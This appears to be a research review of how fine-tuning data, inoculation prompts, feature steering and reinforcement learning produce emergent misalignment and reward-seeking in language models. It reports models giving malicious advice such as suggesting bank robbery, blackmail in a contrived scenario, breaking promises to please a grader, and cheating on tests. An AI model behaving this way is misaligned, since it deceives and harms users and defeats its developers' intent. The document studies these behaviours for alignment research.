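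### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. This control works like a sham edit because it keeps the flawed code and changes only the apparent intent.

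*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight domains, including health and car maintenance. Good advice in the same domains did not cause it. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

To find an internal cause of the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on bad advice, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, fitted to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning, then steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering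 away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The character also brings other behaviours with it, so the model becomes misaligned on unrelated questions.

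They then varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Perhaps the feature has to pass some level before it affects the answers, or perhaps the test misses small changes. Measuring the probabilities of malicious answers at each share would help distinguish these explanations.

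The total number of examples stayed the same, so this experiment also varied the number of good ones. The 5,700 good examples in the 5% mixture may have suppressed the effect of the 300 bad ones, since Wang and colleagues also found that 35 small training steps on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Training on the same 300 bad examples with different numbers of good ones would separate the effects of the two kinds of example.

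### Steering a feature and changing the data

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with steering in four open-weight models. To find candidate features, they compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice from the same domain, so changes due to the domain should cancel out. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

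The features that rose most during fine-tuning were not generally the most effective for steering. How much a feature changes after a training edit therefore does not reliably predict its influence on behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the effective features. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of the 23 cases, which supports using a feature's activity on training data to predict how the data will change the model internally.

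The behaviour was harder to reproduce. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after fine-tuning at the same learning rate on different material.

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected human-written documents, tidied up | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on those documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

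The human-written documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even their small effect may come from general damage to the models. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the content matters. But the same content had less effect when people wrote it, either because it wasn't in the form of answers to questions or because language models phrase things differently from people. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written answers to separate these explanations. They used only one seed throughout.

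The source of the answers also mattered in an experiment on Google's Gemini. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied behaviours that a model picked up from a teacher, another model that wrote its training answers. Two of these were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not.

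Deleting examples tests whether the model needs them to learn a behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the deleted examples may still have contributed to it, because the same teacher's other answers can have similar effects. Replacing examples also adds new ones that may suppress the behaviour, so it can disappear even if the originals weren't necessary.

### Changing the stated context

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. Researchers then test the model without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both traits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

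They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but were much less misaligned on other questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a drop in misalignment from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

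Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. This would also explain why training on insecure code did less harm when the code was presented as course material. But their evidence for this explanation is only behavioural, because they measured just the model's answers and the probabilities of those answers.

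Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined how inoculation changes the first weight update. An inoculating prompt reduced the update's expected push towards misaligned answers. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not continue training to see whether this difference lasted.

In a related experiment without inoculation, such first-update measurements predicted how far training would shift the model's preference for misaligned answers on different prompts, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The predictions worked mostly because some prompts were easy to shift with any training. Harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. A prediction can therefore be accurate without identifying what is special about the data.

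Inoculation may also confine a trait to certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction to be evil, could still be misaligned under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Testing only with the default prompt would have missed this.

### Changing activity during fine-tuning

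Researchers can also intervene on the suspected mechanism while fine-tuning on unchanged data, much as Singh and colleagues clamped parts of a small transformer. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes activity representing chosen concepts during training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. It requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the autoencoder's features.

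Nadaf used a similar method with directions taken from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning on bad data. Nadaf gave the model the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, for the speaker's character. Removing activity in this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing activity in a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%.

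Removing the same activity after a model had become misaligned was much less effective, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it afterwards, although other removal methods might work better on the finished model. Adding activity in the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

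Nadaf also reports a result that seems to contradict this, from Drake and Eberstadt, who steered away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning and saw misalignment increase. The rates in the table come from different tests and models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Change during fine-tuning | Misaligned without the change | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1-mini | about 20% | about 3% |
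| Removing the persona subspace, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Steering away from the persona, a 7B model | 24% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues' account can explain all three results. Bad examples push the model to make the persona more active. An inoculation prompt already makes it more active, so training changes the weights less. Removing all activity in the subspace prevents the model from using it to fit the examples. Steering away from the direction leaves it usable but pushes its activity too low, so training compensates by strengthening it. Drake and Eberstadt proposed this last explanation themselves, but they ran only one seed per condition.

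Preventive steering, which adds a persona vector during fine-tuning, fits the same pattern. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to keep training from pushing the weights in the vector's direction. Another paper on inoculation, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), presents prompts as a simpler alternative.

These results are compatible with one account, but they don't show that the methods work through the same mechanism. Tan's inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour, whereas Nadaf's model stopped giving the bad advice it had been learning. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the subspace may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, rather than just stopping the behaviour from spreading. To test the shared account more directly, researchers could measure persona features in inoculated models with neutral prompts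 and with prompts that bring the misalignment back. If the account is right, the features should be active only with the latter.

### What the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. This would be a proxy goal, like running to the end of a CoinRun level. A model with this goal behaves identically to one with the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

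In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership valued. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while the leadership valued honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required breaking a promise to complete. They avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might recognise them as a test.

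The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The table shows how often each one broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies trained on similar documents, so the difference depends on what the documents claimed. A control makes it unlikely that the late checkpoint was just more responsive to any such claims. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models became more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training, while their sensitivity to conflicts between other authorities changed little.

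Højmark and colleagues changed the training documents but not the reinforcement-learning run, so their comparison of checkpoints can't show which property of the run increased reward-seeking. Their measure is also behavioural and doesn't identify an internal representation of the grader. However, they also compared two versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that training it to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

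The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect.

### Variety in the training environments

Theoretical work tries to explain when reinforcement learning would favour reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, this is

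Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, s̄ is the average of s, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 20% of answers show a trait, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of all others by 0.95. The share then rises to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04.

Training can change how common a trait is even when the reward doesn't directly depend on that trait. In a simulation with a fixed reward function, traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. The paper also applies the equation to small language models, measuring traits in their outputs or internal activity.

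Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on different reinforcement-learning set-ups.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If 1,000 updates are spread over ten environments, about 100 can reinforce a habit that helps in only one environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that helps in every environment. In the toy model, when reasoning about reward is less likely at the start, the environments must be more varied for it to dominate after training.

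Researchers could test the prediction in language models by training them on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, using the same amount of computation each time, and applying Højmark's method to the resulting models. As with CoinRun levels, more environments would also mean less practice in each. A suitable sham edit would add the same number of environments but let one simple habit, unrelated to the grader, succeed in all of them. If reward-seeking increased equally in both conditions, variety alone would not explain the increase.

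More varied training environments may also fail to correct reward-seeking once it has formed. Moving the coin in CoinRun penalises agents that just run to the end of the level. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns a high reward in any environment, so adding environments doesn't necessarily penalise it.

### Recruiting an existing mechanism

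A language model has already learned much before fine-tuning begins. Steering could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and Nadaf found the persona subspace before any fine-tuning on bad data. In these cases, the data edits probably show what leads the model to use an existing mechanism rather than what caused the mechanism to form.

The methods are also biased towards the conclusion that fine-tuning recruits existing features. Vetter and colleagues note that comparing features before and after fine-tuning, as they did, shows only how existing features change. A sparse autoencoder fitted before fine-tuning has no entry for a feature that forms later. Nadaf's experiment is stronger evidence for recruitment because removing a subspace identified in advance prevented the misalignment. But that subspace came from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so it could have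 formed during that training or during pretraining.

Testing the formation claim would require editing the pretraining text, as in the experiments on grammar and facts. Researchers could train small models with and without stories about villains, look for a malicious persona in both, and then fine-tune both on bad advice. If the persona formed in the model trained without the stories, they were not necessary for it. If it didn't form there but that model still became broadly misaligned, something other than the persona must have led to the misalignment during fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing budget to filter or add such documents during pretraining.
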